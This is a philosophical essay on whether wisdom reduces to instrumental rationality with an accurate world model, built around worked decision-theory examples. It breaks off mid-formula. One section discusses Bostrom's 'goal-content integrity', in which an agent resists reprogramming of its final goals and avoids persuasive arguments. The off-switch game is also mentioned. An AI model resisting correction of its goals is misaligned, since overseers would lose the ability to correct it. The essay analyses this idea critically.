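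The test isolates the preference that Parfit had in mind, but it relies on our intuition that the preference is irrational and does not explain why. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), an earlier post on the same blog, argues that the preference is irrational because it draws an arbitrary line and fails to treat like cases alike. A follower of Hume will ask why pains on different days are "like cases" for someone who cares about the day. Most people think a mother may care more about her own child than about a stranger's, so they accept some preferences that treat similar cases differently. Calling the mother's distinction relevant but the Tuesday man's arbitrary requires a view about what is worth caring about. If one such view is correct, rationality is broad in Stanovich's sense and covers desires too.

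Defenders of the lean account need not settle that dispute to argue that instrumental reasoning can apply to final ends. They can appeal to deliberation that changes what a person wants, ends she acquires for the sake of other ends, and uncertainty about what her ends are.

### Deliberating from the motives one has

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams starts with a simple model in which a person has a reason to do something if it would satisfy one of her desires. He calls this model "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complex. In Williams's revised model, a person's reasons still depend on her "subjective motivational set", but this set includes her loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as her desires.

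Williams also takes deliberation to include more than finding means. A person may work out how to fit several projects into one life, or decide which matters most to her. Imagination can add or remove desires. A man who has always wanted to run a restaurant may vividly picture the hours and unpaid bills for the first time and no longer want it. Someone else may picture how a widowed neighbour spends his evenings and begin to want to visit him.

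The lean account can include most of this. An accurate world model covers what running a restaurant would be like, and the man's picture of that was incomplete. But deliberation of this kind has to start from something the person already cares about. In a later paper, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him to treat her better, however well he deliberated. Williams is willing to call him selfish and brutal, but denies that he has a reason to change. If the husband's beliefs are also accurate and he gets what he wants, the lean account has no grounds for denying that he is wise.

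Parfit has a good answer to the objection that nobody who thought clearly and knew all the facts would keep such desires. If the objection is true because of how we define "thinking clearly", the definition must already rule out the bad desires, and anyone who defines it that way concedes that something is wrong with the desires themselves. If the objection is a prediction about people, it is hard to know whether it is true. Even if it were, Parfit says, a complete theory of rationality should imply that the desires are irrational, instead of relying on clear thinkers never to have them.

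### Ends acquired for the sake of other ends

In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz argues that a person can have an instrumental reason to acquire a new final end. He calls an end "maieutic" if a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Suppose a student wants a career she cares about for its own sake. If she goes into medicine merely as a way of having a career, she won't get one. She has to start wanting to heal people. She chose this end because it would give her a career to care about, but once she has this end, she treats a patient because the patient is ill.

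This adds to Hume's account, and it fits much of ordinary life. People look for a cause to support or someone to love, and they would be disappointed to find only a means to something they already wanted.

However, a maieutic end does not by itself distinguish a good new end from a bad one. A lonely man who wants something to live for might find it in a chess club or in a violent gang. If he would be equally devoted to either, either would satisfy this want. His other ends, such as staying out of prison, may favour the chess club, but if he had no such ends, instrumental reasoning would give him no reason to prefer it. And some agents have no maieutic ends. The paperclip maximiser, for example, wants only paperclips.

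### Being unsure of one's own ends

People are often unsure what they want for its own sake. An agent in this position can spread probability over several utility functions, each describing ends it might have, and score an action by how well it does under all of them:

Score(a) = Σ P(u) · E[u(a)]

Here *u* is a candidate utility function, P(u) is the probability that it describes the agent's real ends, and E[u(a)] is the expected utility of action *a* under *u*.

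A woman's employer offers her a promotion abroad. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that achievement at work is what she ultimately cares about, and a 40 per cent chance that it is closeness to her friends. She can take the promotion, stay where she is, or ask for a six-month posting. The middle columns show expected utilities, chosen for illustration.

| Option | If her end is achievement | If her end is closeness | Score |
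|---|---|---|---|
| Take the promotion | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Take the six-month posting | 7 | 7 | 7 |

She should take the posting, although it would not be her best option if she were certain of either end. The calculation leads to a compromise that gives her time to learn more about herself, which many people would call wise. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* argues similarly that a competent thinker should currently be very unsure about morality, and should therefore gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until moral philosophy is solved. The off-switch game, a model of a machine that is unsure what its owner wants, applies the same kind of reasoning to someone else's ends. But gathering resources may not count as caution, since a person who accumulates money and influence while deciding what to do with them might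 not seem very restrained to others.

The formula also adds numbers that may have no common scale. Multiplying every value in a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, just as measuring a room in millimetres instead of centimetres leaves its size unchanged. If the woman multiplies the closeness column by ten, staying scores 41.2, the posting 32.2 and the promotion 6, so she should stay. If she multiplies the achievement column by ten instead, the promotion scores 60, the posting 44.8 and staying 16, so she should take the promotion. Any of the three options can win, depending on the units chosen for each function, and that choice is arbitrary.

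She could give the worst option under each function a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. The posting then wins with 0.655, against 0.6 for the promotion and 0.4 for staying. But suppose she adds the option of staying and betraying her oldest friend, which would be worth 2 for achievement and −90 for closeness. The closeness scale now has to extend down to −90, so the difference between staying and leaving shrinks. The promotion now scores 0.96, the posting 0.763 and staying 0.4, which means she should leave the country because of an option she has no intention of taking. Her preferences under each function do not determine how much achievement matters compared with closeness, so she needs some other way to compare them.

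### Making a vague end definite

The woman can do this calculation only if she can already state both of her possible ends. Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins think that much of deliberation happens before someone can do that. Aristotle says that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. Kolnai's paper *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) contradicts him in its title. When someone compares two means, each usually serves some of her ends and harms others, so she has to weigh the ends as well.

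Wiggins thinks a person has to specify a vague want, such as living well, a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, before she can look for means to it. A couple who want an interesting holiday may consider a week of museums, then a walk along the coast, and realize from their reactions that they were hoping for time to talk. Realizing this is a step in their reasoning, but it does not tell them how to bring anything about.

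Some philosophers use the same point to argue that wisdom is not a skill. They say a wise person can and should deliberate about her final end, whereas a skilled person takes the end of the skill for granted. Cheng-hung Tsai calls this the Deliberation Objection in *Wisdom*. Tsai, who thinks wisdom is a skill in living well, answers that experts can and should deliberate about their ends too. Medicine supports his answer, since a doctor whose patient is dying has to decide whether healing now means a few more weeks of life or less pain, and better doctors seem to decide this better.

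It is less clear whether specification is a problem for the identity claim. If the couple wanted time to talk all along, they have learned a fact about themselves, and an accurate world model would have included it. But perhaps the museum and the coast would have satisfied their vague want equally well, and they made it specific by choosing. In that case they might still have chosen well or badly, and the lean account would need to explain the difference without appealing to a fact they discovered or a means they overlooked.

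### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that people cannot properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Her main examples are having a first child and, in fiction, becoming a vampire. A person deciding whether to become a vampire can ask vampires, and they may all recommend it, but she cannot tell what their lives are like from the inside, and their enthusiasm might only be a result of having become vampires. Paul's argument limits what Williams can expect from imagination. It also raises a difficulty for the formula above, since a person cannot easily assign utilities to a kind of life she cannot imagine. Paul suggests that in such cases we can choose partly to discover who we will become.

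Richard Pettigrew, who works within decision theory, thinks it can handle these choices. A woman who does not know how much she would value being a parent can treat her own future utilities as something uncertain and estimate them from what has happened to people like her. This is the outside view that Ruthenis recommends to physicists. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew also answers the harder question of whose preferences should count when they change. He proposes that we evaluate each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that a person's different selves assign to it. With only a present self and one later self, this becomes:

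U(outcome) = w · U_now(outcome) + (1 − w) · U_later(outcome)

Suppose the woman now rates a life without children 8 and parenthood 3. If she stays childless, her later self will also rate that life 8, so the average is 8 whatever the weights are. If she becomes a parent, her later self will rate parenthood 9, so the average is 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight given to her present preferences. Parenthood is better when *w* is less than one-sixth.

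The averaging rule can also favour a pill that would make her want only to count blades of grass. Her present self gives this life 0 and her later self would give it 10, so the average is 10(1 − *w*), which is more than 8 when *w* is below 20 per cent. On these numbers, any weighting that puts parenthood above childlessness puts the pill above both. Pettigrew is not committed to this result, because he does not have to give every later self the same weight. A defender could give the grass-counter very little weight because she has so little in common with the woman who took the pill, which seems sensible. But parenthood also changes people a great deal, so the defender needs something beyond the averaging rule to decide which changes justify a lower weight. Averaging also requires putting the two selves' utilities on one scale, as the woman with the promotion had to do with her two possible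 ends.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), offers an account of how the mother differs from the grass-counter. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she grasps only dimly, like a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. At first she may need a good grade to keep her listening, but she sees this as a poor substitute for the reason she hopes to have. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a better understanding than the student yet has. A woman who prepares for parenthood in this way works towards a value and corrects her idea of it as she goes, while someone who swallows the pill does neither.

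The lean account could say that the student wants to love music and has chosen an effective means. She would refuse a certificate that got her the grade and her friends' admiration but let her stop listening, so she must want to love music for its own sake. Callard can agree and still point out that the student's want is incomplete. She does not know what it is to love a symphony, and she expects to learn this from the music. She cannot work out what she ought to learn from her present wants alone. If she can be right or wrong about the music's value, she is finding something out. Otherwise it is hard to say why her later taste is an improvement and not just a change.

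### Agents that guard their ends

An aspirant welcomes a change in what she values, but Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent would usually resist a change to its final goals, because its present ones are more likely to be achieved if it keeps them. He calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". A paperclip maximiser would refuse to be reprogrammed to plant forests because it would expect far fewer paperclips to be made. It would refuse even if it expected to be content with the new goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more.

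He thinks this motive is in one sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself exactly may not need any particular body to achieve its goals, but a copy with different goals would not pursue them.

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception. The first is social signalling, as when an agent makes promise-keeping a final goal to win trading partners. Second, an agent may change its goals because others have preferences about them. Third, it may already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Fourth, it may delete part of its utility function to save storage space. If that part matters only in a situation with a one in a million chance of arising, and would then be worth 1,000, its expected value is 0.001. The agent should delete it if storing it would lose more expected value than that. In all four cases, the agent approves the change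 using the goals it had beforehand.

Bostrom observes that humans often let their final values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. Someone may decide to have a child expecting to love it for its own sake, even though she does not particularly like children now. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares for another person in this way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent, which she can have only if her values change.

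Most people would call it wise for a recovering alcoholic to avoid bars, or for a kind man to refuse a drug that would make him cruel. Both are protecting what they care about. A twenty-year-old who lives for status and avoids anyone who might teach him to value friendship is also protecting what he cares about, but most people would not call him wise. We could explain the difference by saying that sobriety and kindness are better ends than status. The lean account cannot explain it this way, because it has no standard for ranking final ends.

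Another explanation is closer to the lean account. A wise person distinguishes between being persuaded and merely being changed. She will listen to an argument against her way of life but will not take a drug that has the same effect. An agent that is certain of its ends has no use for this distinction. If a sound argument would stop the maximiser from making paperclips, it should avoid the argument as it would a computer virus with the same effect, because both would mean fewer paperclips. An agent that is unsure of its ends can treat the argument, but not the virus, as evidence about which utility function is really its own. It can then guard its ends against tampering and still learn about them. However, this works only if the right ends are among the candidates it considers. If it gives friendship zero probability of being one of its ends, no argument will change that.

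### Acting from practices instead of goals

Everything so far assumes that a rational agent has final ends, whether or not it can choose them. Peli Grietzer rejects this assumption in *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient. He claims that rational people do not have goals, but instead align their actions with practices such as mathematics, friendship and art, each of which has its own standards and its own ways of improving them. His formula is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly, and would not use stolen money to found a school that teaches it.

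Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes good mathematics as part of a larger story that leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. A mathematician working on a promising proof is already doing something worthwhile, and she is also helping future mathematics. Grietzer thinks it would be artificial to divide this into a final end and a means. He adds that this works only if the practice has a suitable structure. Of the things a mathematician can do as mathematics, the excellent ones must usually also be about the best for producing more excellent mathematics. An exception would be a billionaire offering $100 billion to mathematics on condition that a leading researcher do some long division by hand. The long division would help mathematics enormously without being excellent mathematics.

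On Grietzer's account, people can reason about what is worth pursuing by examining how their activities support one another, without first settling on a list of final ends. For example, someone defending research in quantum physics often mentions the technology that came from it. Grietzer thinks these benefits are evidence that the physics belongs to a flourishing whole and is worth doing for its own sake, while a reader who separates ends from means may conclude that the technology was the point and the physics only a means.

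He gives a rough version of the decision rule for qualities such as honesty. The agent adds a score for how honest the present action is to a score, with a lower cap, for how honest it expects to be later. Suppose the caps are 10 and 3. Complete frankness might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly more tactful answer that keeps a conversation going might score 8.5 + 2 = 10.5, so the agent gives that answer. A large lie that would make it far more honest in future scores at most 0 + 3, so it refuses to lie, whereas an agent that cared only about the total amount of honesty might lie.

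The agent that follows this rule is still maximising a sum, and Grietzer concedes in a footnote that such deliberation may count as maximising expected utility. He says only that the utility function would look unnatural, because it has to refer to the agent's actions as well as their results. So the essay does not rule out that decision theory can represent a wise person. It is a stronger challenge to the assumption that she settles her ends before looking for means.

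The formula also fits some terrible practices. In a blood feud, each family avenges its dead by killing, which gives the other family more deaths to avenge. The feud promotes vengeance vengefully, and very reliably. Grietzer can exclude it because he requires the excellence of a practice to go with other things that already seem valuable, such as clear expositions and elegant proofs in mathematics. But then people have to know something about what is valuable before they can tell which practices to join. A commenter on the Substack version of Grietzer's essay, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue*, has a related worry about machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, following the formula just means optimising optimally. If its nature is something else, Grietzer needs to say what that is and why it would agree with human virtues.

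### Whether there was already an answer

Parfit (2001) distinguishes what a person has reason to do from what it is rational for her to do. Facts determine her reasons, while her rationality depends on her beliefs. If she wrongly believes that her hotel is on fire, it may be rational for her to jump into the canal, although she has no reason to. Something similar may hold for ends. Suppose it was already a fact, before the student chose medicine, that healing people would suit her better than practising law. She could then have rationally chosen law on the evidence she had and still have chosen the wrong end.

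If there are facts of this kind, choosing an end is largely discovery. The probabilities in Σ P(u) · E[u(a)] are then estimates of something real, and an accurate world model would include those facts. Someone who accepts the identity claim could treat the student's mistake like any other false belief about herself.

If there was no such fact, the probabilities can't be right or wrong, and she partly settled the answer by choosing and by becoming a doctor. Some people may still settle such questions better than others who know as much and plan as well, in which case their wisdom involves more than the identity claim allows. If nobody settles them better or worse, the identity claim survives, but only because a final end can't be chosen wisely or unwisely.

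The identity claim is strongest if there is already a fact about which final end to choose before an agent reasons about it. But a fact about which end suits an agent may depend entirely on what the agent is like. Nuclear war may suit the madman at the button perfectly, and only a fact about which ends are worth having could show that he has made a mistake.

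## Whether knowing what matters is part of an accurate world model

If there are facts about which ends are worth having, the madman at the button may be unaware of one, and a defender of the identity claim could argue that his world model is inaccurate after all. Whether this defence works depends on what "knowing what matters" means. It can mean knowing what is valuable, noticing which features of a situation bear on what to do, or grasping something that people seem to learn only by living through it.

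### Facts about value

Moral realists hold that some things are right or valuable regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, "cruelty is wrong" is true in much the same way as "lead is poisonous", and someone who doesn't believe it is missing a fact. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Some think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe facts but always fail, as people did when they called someone a witch. Others think that a person who calls cruelty wrong is expressing disapproval rather than describing anything.

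If anti-realists about value are right, a wise woman has no knowledge of value that a madman lacks. They still want different things, so anyone who calls only her wise is praising what she wants. But if wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, what she wants can't be part of what makes her wise.

Realism looks more helpful to the identity claim, because a complete model of the world would include facts about value, but no real agent has a complete model. A defender would say that Gandhi's model needed to cover only what bore on his ends. By that standard, the madman's model can leave out value. The wrongness of the war does not affect whether the button works or how many cities burn, so leaving it out will not make any of his predictions fail. The defender therefore has to require every wise agent to know about value, whatever the agent wants. This requirement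 is reasonable, but it does not follow from instrumental rationality.

### Whether knowing what is good moves anyone

Suppose the madman did come to believe that the war would be wrong. He might press the button anyway. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith sets out three claims that are each plausible but hard to hold together:

- Moral judgements express beliefs about matters of fact.
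- Someone who judges an action right has some motivation to do it.
- Beliefs motivate people only in combination with desires, and no belief guarantees that a desire is present.

An anti-realist can escape the conflict by denying that moral judgements are beliefs, which leaves no knowledge of value for a world model to contain. Others may reject the second claim and say that a thief can know that stealing is wrong without feeling any reluctance, so a complete world model would not give him better ends. Only someone who rejects the third claim can easily use knowledge of value to defend the identity claim.

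Smith tries to keep all three claims by qualifying the one about motivation. Roughly, to believe that I ought to return a lost wallet is to believe that I would want to return it if I were fully rational. If I believe this and have no desire to return it, my attitudes do not fit together, and I am irrational by my own standards. This explains why moral beliefs usually motivate people but sometimes do not, as in the case of Whitcomb's depressed sage. The unmotivated person's fault is that his desires do not follow his beliefs about value. He can have this fault without having a false belief or a bad plan, so Smith is using a broader idea of rationality than the identity claim does.

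McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives the defender more support by arguing that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, which he compares to perception. When she sees that a grieving friend needs company, that is her whole reason for staying. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her staying would not show kindness. McDowell concludes that virtue is this sensitivity, and so is a form of knowledge.

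One objection is that two people could see the same need and only one of them stay to help. McDowell, following Aristotle, replies that the person who leaves does not see the need quite as clearly, because his wish to be elsewhere clouds his view. He adds that a virtuous person's view of the situation silences the reasons against acting well, rather than outweighing them. For example, a brave man who wades into a river after a child knows that the current is dangerous, but he does not treat the danger as a reason to stay on the bank.

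This seems a fair description of some brave people. But the strength of the current must make some difference, because wading in would be pointless if he were certain to drown before he reached the child. Something like weighing has to settle whether the situation calls for a rescue. The article *John McDowell's theory of moral sensibility* divides the capacity into recognising values and requirements, and silencing the reasons that could interfere with them. Recognising values could well be knowledge, but silencing competing reasons sounds more like a condition of the will. That supports the critics who say McDowell has built a desire into what he calls perception.

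If McDowell is right, the identity claim could be literally true, because an agent with a clear enough view of the world would have good ends. But defending it this way requires giving up the any-end claim, and with it the expected utility formula's separation of beliefs from preferences.

### Which facts to attend to

Knowing what matters can also mean picking out the few facts about a situation that bear on what to do. Having an accurate world model does not seem to guarantee that a person can do this.

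Suppose two doctors are advising a woman of eighty-four with a failing heart. An operation would give her four more years, all in full-time care, while tablets would give her one more year at home. The first doctor is right about 99 of 100 facts about her case but does not know that she fears dependence more than death. The second is right about only 80, including that one. Most of his mistakes are about things like her brother's job, but he also thinks the operation would give her only six months. The first doctor has the better model if we count correct facts, but most people in her position would rather take advice from the second.

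A defender of the lean account can explain this by weighting errors by their effect on the decision:

Loss(m) = EU(a_best) − EU(a_m)

Here a_best is the best action, and a_m is the action that looks best according to model *m*. Both expected utilities use the true facts. Suppose the patient values a year at home at 10 and a year in care at −5. The tablets are worth 10 to her and the operation −20. The first doctor assumes that she would value a year in care at 6, so he thinks the operation is worth 24 and recommends it, at a loss of 30. The second doctor recommends the tablets, so the loss is zero.

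| Doctor | Facts right out of 100 | Loss if the end is what the patient values | Loss if the end is the longest possible life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 30 | 0 |
| Second | 80 | 0 | 3 years |

In the last column, the doctors use the same two models, but the goal is to keep her alive as long as possible. The first doctor's ignorance of her fears is now harmless. The second doctor's mistake about the operation, which did no harm before, leads him to recommend the tablets, which shortens her life by three years. So how serious an error is depends on what the decision is for.

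Defenders of the view that wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model should measure accuracy by weighting each fact by how much it matters to the agent's ends. This answers the objection that someone could know nearly everything and still miss what matters. But a doctor who cared only about his patients' survival rates would have no reason to find out what a patient feared if it didn't affect survival. Many people would call his ignorance unwise, but this view could not, because knowing about the fear would not help him get what he wants.

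### How agents find what is relevant

The formula measures a loss once the true facts are known. But a doctor has to decide what to ask before he knows the answers, and he cannot ask about everything. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke calls the ability to focus on what is relevant "relevance realization". Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* that explaining this ability is a pervasive problem for cognitive science.

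Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can completely capture the ability to recognize what matters. A program that looks for the best solution needs a definite set of possibilities to search. Choosing that set is another problem, which needs its own set of possibilities, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because an agent must already have picked out the relevant features of its situation to know which rule applies. They think living things can frame their own problems because living things have their own goals, which ultimately come from the need to stay alive. In their view, a program has only the goals that people give it, so nothing is good or bad for it.

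If Jaeger and colleagues are right, calculation could never supply everything that a wise person notices. Their regress shows that no agent can justify from the ground up its choice of what to consider. But an agent could start with habits of attention that it got from evolution, training or upbringing, and revise them when they fail. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can mimic relevance realization in part, and people do it imperfectly too. Jaeger and colleagues also attribute the ability to bacteria, so a person needs much more than this to be wise.

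In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) used Vervaeke's theory to design R3Con, a system that answers questions about large collections of documents. One of their example questions is how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and cuttings whose writers rarely understand what they are seeing. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, which means little until the reader finds the log in which the captain plans to tie his own hands to the wheel.

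R3Con has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others, and on this second pass it identifies the corpse as the captain. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed on the deaths aboard the ship. It also beat the best rival by about 20 percentage points on one test of reasoning over many documents and 8 on another.

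These results suggest that a program can find relevant details much more reliably by revising its initial assessments, as a defender of the lean account would expect. But the researchers gave R3Con its question. If they had asked about Victorian shipping instead, different details would have been relevant, and the system could not have worked out from the documents which question was worth asking.

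### Seeing what a situation calls for

In ordinary life, people often have to notice that there is a question at all. Rosalind Hursthouse, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that practically wise people can tell when someone is hurt or frightened behind a smile, or when apparent shiftiness is only embarrassment. In *Practical Wisdom*, Hursthouse (2006) complains that philosophers usually contrast wise people with wicked or weak-willed people. She thinks the better comparison is with people who are naturally good but inexperienced.

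A warm-hearted young man at a dinner party jokes about divorce and does not notice his hostess's smile stiffen. An older guest notices and changes the subject. Both guests want equally to be kind, but the older one has a better model of the hostess. The lean account explains well why the older guest is wiser.

The instrumental view does less well with a manager who could spare an employee's feelings by letting him take credit for a colleague's work. She can see that he will be upset if she refuses, and that the colleague has a right to the credit. McDowell says that a kind person must be able to tell which of these considerations to act on, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. He thinks no set of rules could capture this ability, because there would always be cases where applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong even to the person who wrote them.

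The lack of rules is no more a problem for the identity claim than Farber's sense of when to interrupt. The problem is that the manager may predict everyone's reactions perfectly and still have to judge that the colleague's right counts for more than the employee's feelings. In an expected utility calculation, that judgement is part of the utility function, U.

### Wisdom that sayings do not pass on

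Some philosophers compare virtue to skills such as carpentry and sailing. Hasselberger explains in *Knowing More than We Can Tell* that, on these theories, people acquire virtue and skills through experience and cannot fully reduce what they know to rules. If wisdom is like this, true statements may not be enough to pass it on.

Around 2016, a LessWrong writer called Sable gave a friend's younger brother, Luke, a list of methods that had helped Sable through college, but Luke dropped out after his first year. In *Wisdom Cannot Be Unzipped*, Sable compares a saying to a compressed computer file, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it. "A stitch in time saves nine" may remind an experienced person of a small debt that grew or a warning light she ignored until her car broke down, while someone without such memories hears a remark about sewing.

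Luke's story is weak evidence for this. Sable agrees in the comments that Luke's leaving college probably had little to do with the list, and another commenter asks whether Luke ever read it. A different commenter argues, more usefully, that the wisdom is the experience itself, which was never in the saying.

Duncan Sabien coined the word "sazen" for a phrase that accurately sums up an idea but cannot convey it to someone who doesn't already understand it. His example is an instruction for doing a backflip: jump as high as you can, throw your hands straight up, then bring your knees to your hands. A gymnast will recognise this as correct, but a beginner could follow every word and be badly hurt. He may also think he has understood the instruction, because it makes sense. Sabien believes wisdom nearly always comes in this form. If much of wisdom is amortised optimisation, as Laine proposes,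 a saying only labels the stored results. Sabien thinks it can still help someone learn from one mistake instead of several, because she can recognise the mistake as part of a pattern.

In *Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"*, another LessWrong writer, Raemon, describes a graduate student who is warned to pace herself or burn out. She thinks this means she might be tired and unproductive for a week, so she carries on and burns out. Suppose that she would lose four weeks of work by pacing herself, and that otherwise she has a 30 per cent chance of burning out. If she loses one week to burnout, the expected loss is 0.3 weeks and she should carry on. If she loses forty weeks, the expected loss is 12 weeks and she should slow down. She believed the warning, but on these figures she underestimated the loss from burnout by a factor of forty.

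Raemon thinks lessons like this are hard to absorb when they require a very large change in a belief, or when a person's identity depends on the old belief. A student who thinks good people always give their all may find the warning too threatening to take seriously.

The defender can reply that this shows only how hard it is for people to communicate, since speech is slow and listeners fill the gaps with their own assumptions. How bad burnout is and how a backflip works are still facts that a world model can include. Even if Paul is right that people cannot imagine some experiences beforehand, an agent that somehow acquired the memory of such an experience would have the missing knowledge.

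Sabien partly agrees, since he thinks any experience can probably be conveyed. He thinks doing so takes work, and mentions that his partner, Logan Strohl, wrote 14,000 words to explain an eight-word sentence about observation. Raemon points out that readers of *1984* learn something about living in a dystopia without living in one. He also spent two hours trying to learn what competitive games had taught George Wang about practice, and reports only partial success.

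According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers prefer to define wisdom as understanding because they doubt that a person could become wise just by being told how to live. The defender can accept this too, because a good world model represents connections like the ones the student needed to grasp between overwork, exhaustion and her future output.

A vivid experience can also teach someone a falsehood. Raemon says a novel left him with a vague belief that rationality would give people superpowers, and he now thinks it does not do so within months or even years. So a deeply felt lesson is wisdom only if it is true, which favours the lean account.

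The reply is convincing wherever experience corrects an estimate, but experience may not always work that way. Suppose a woman cuts her working hours after her husband's death to spend more time with her children, and says she finally understands that life is short. She may have underestimated how quickly her children would grow up, in which case her world model has improved. But suppose she would have made the same predictions before her husband died, and her wants have changed, like those of the man who gave up status for friendship. Then her younger self would have acted the same way even if she had known everything the woman now knows about what would happen. If the woman has learned anything, it is how much her children mattered, and that can correct her world model only if there was a fact about how much they mattered.

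## Whether restraint follows from maximising expected utility

Someone who expects to find out later that she was wrong has a reason to avoid what she cannot undo. Wise people often respond by waiting, asking, or choosing something they can reverse. Maximising expected utility often leads to similar restraint, although the formula contains no term for caution. An agent that follows it will often postpone a decision, spend resources on information, lower its estimates of its own best ideas, and let somebody else choose. Critics of the identity claim underrate the formula when they object that such an agent would just act on its best estimate. But the agent shows this restraint only while it is unsure, and only about matters that affect what it wants.

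### Waiting before an irreversible act

Suppose a landowner can drain a wetland and farm it. Draining it has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 to her, and a 40 per cent chance of causing floods and being worth −120. Nobody could restore the wetland afterwards. The expected utility of draining it now is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−120) = 12, and that of leaving it alone forever is 0, so if those are her only options, she should drain it.

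Suppose a year-long survey would show whether the floods would come, and losing a year's crops would cut the gain from 100 to 90. If she waits, she will drain the wetland only if the survey finds it safe, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. She should wait, even though draining today also looks worthwhile.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea behind this calculation, as did Claude Henry in the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists even if the landowner does not dislike risk. She waits because the survey might change her mind, and if she drained now, she could not act on what she learned.

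Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first, quasi-option value, is the value of learning, given that the landowner preserves the wetland for now. If she waited a year but learned nothing, draining would then be worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 120 = 6. The survey raises the value of waiting from 6 to 54, so the quasi-option value is 48. The second quantity is the advantage of waiting over draining today, 54 − 12 = 42, which corresponds to a measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for investments.

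The advantage of waiting depends heavily on the figures. If the chance of a safe result were above about 92 per cent, the landowner should drain at once, because the survey would be too unlikely to prevent a mistake to justify the lost crops. She should also drain now if she could cheaply refill the wetland, so that a bad result was worth −10 to her and draining now was worth 56. The same is true if the floods would ruin only her neighbours and she does not care about them, so that a bad result is worth −5 to her and draining now is worth 58. Maximising expected utility gives this landowner no reason to wait for the survey, though a wise one presumably still would.

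### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result in 1967 that explains why learning first is so often the better plan. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states it as follows:

Σ P(E) · max EU(a|E) ≥ max EU(a)

Here E stands for something the agent might learn, and EU(a|E) is the expected utility of action *a* after the agent learns E. The left side is the value of choosing the best action after learning E, and the right side is the value of choosing the best action now. Learning can't make the agent worse off in expectation because the agent can still do what it was going to do, whatever it learns.

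For the landowner, a free and instant survey that is always right would raise the value of her decision from 12 to 60. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, it would raise the value to 38.4. If it were right 55 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because she should drain the wetland whatever the result. So information has value for a maximiser only when it might change her decision. This fits much of what people admire in a wise adviser, who asks questions that could change the plan rather than asking more just to be thorough.

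Good assumed that the information is free, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that the agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. Neth doubts that real agents can be certain of this. Correct revision is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent will allow for faults in its own reasoning. If it assigns any chance to revising wrongly, it should turn down free information in some situations. A man who knows that he panics over ambiguous test results may be right not to have the test. He is still being instrumentally rational, since he is serving his ends as well as his reasoning allows, but knowing one's limits can be a reason to learn less.

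### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a charity evaluator estimates the value of ten projects, all of which are worth nothing. Each estimate is unbiased, as likely to be too high as too low. But if she picks the project with the highest estimate, she will probably pick one she has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

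The curse gets worse as an agent compares more options. In *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, Cook (2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution. Because the distribution is symmetrical, the highest draw is on average half this distance above the mean. If an agent compares 3 worthless projects, its highest estimate will therefore be 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. The error rises to about 1.5 for 10 projects, 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. An agent that can search through more plans than a person will tend to overestimate its favourite plan by more, unless it corrects for this.

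The curse has less effect when one option is much better than the others. In their main example, Smith and Winkler compared three options whose true values were evenly spaced. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the errors, the decision maker chooses the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they differ by three, she chooses it 98 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.07 on average. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, because the original paper understated the average disappointment.

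The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what one already believed about options of that kind. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is:

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

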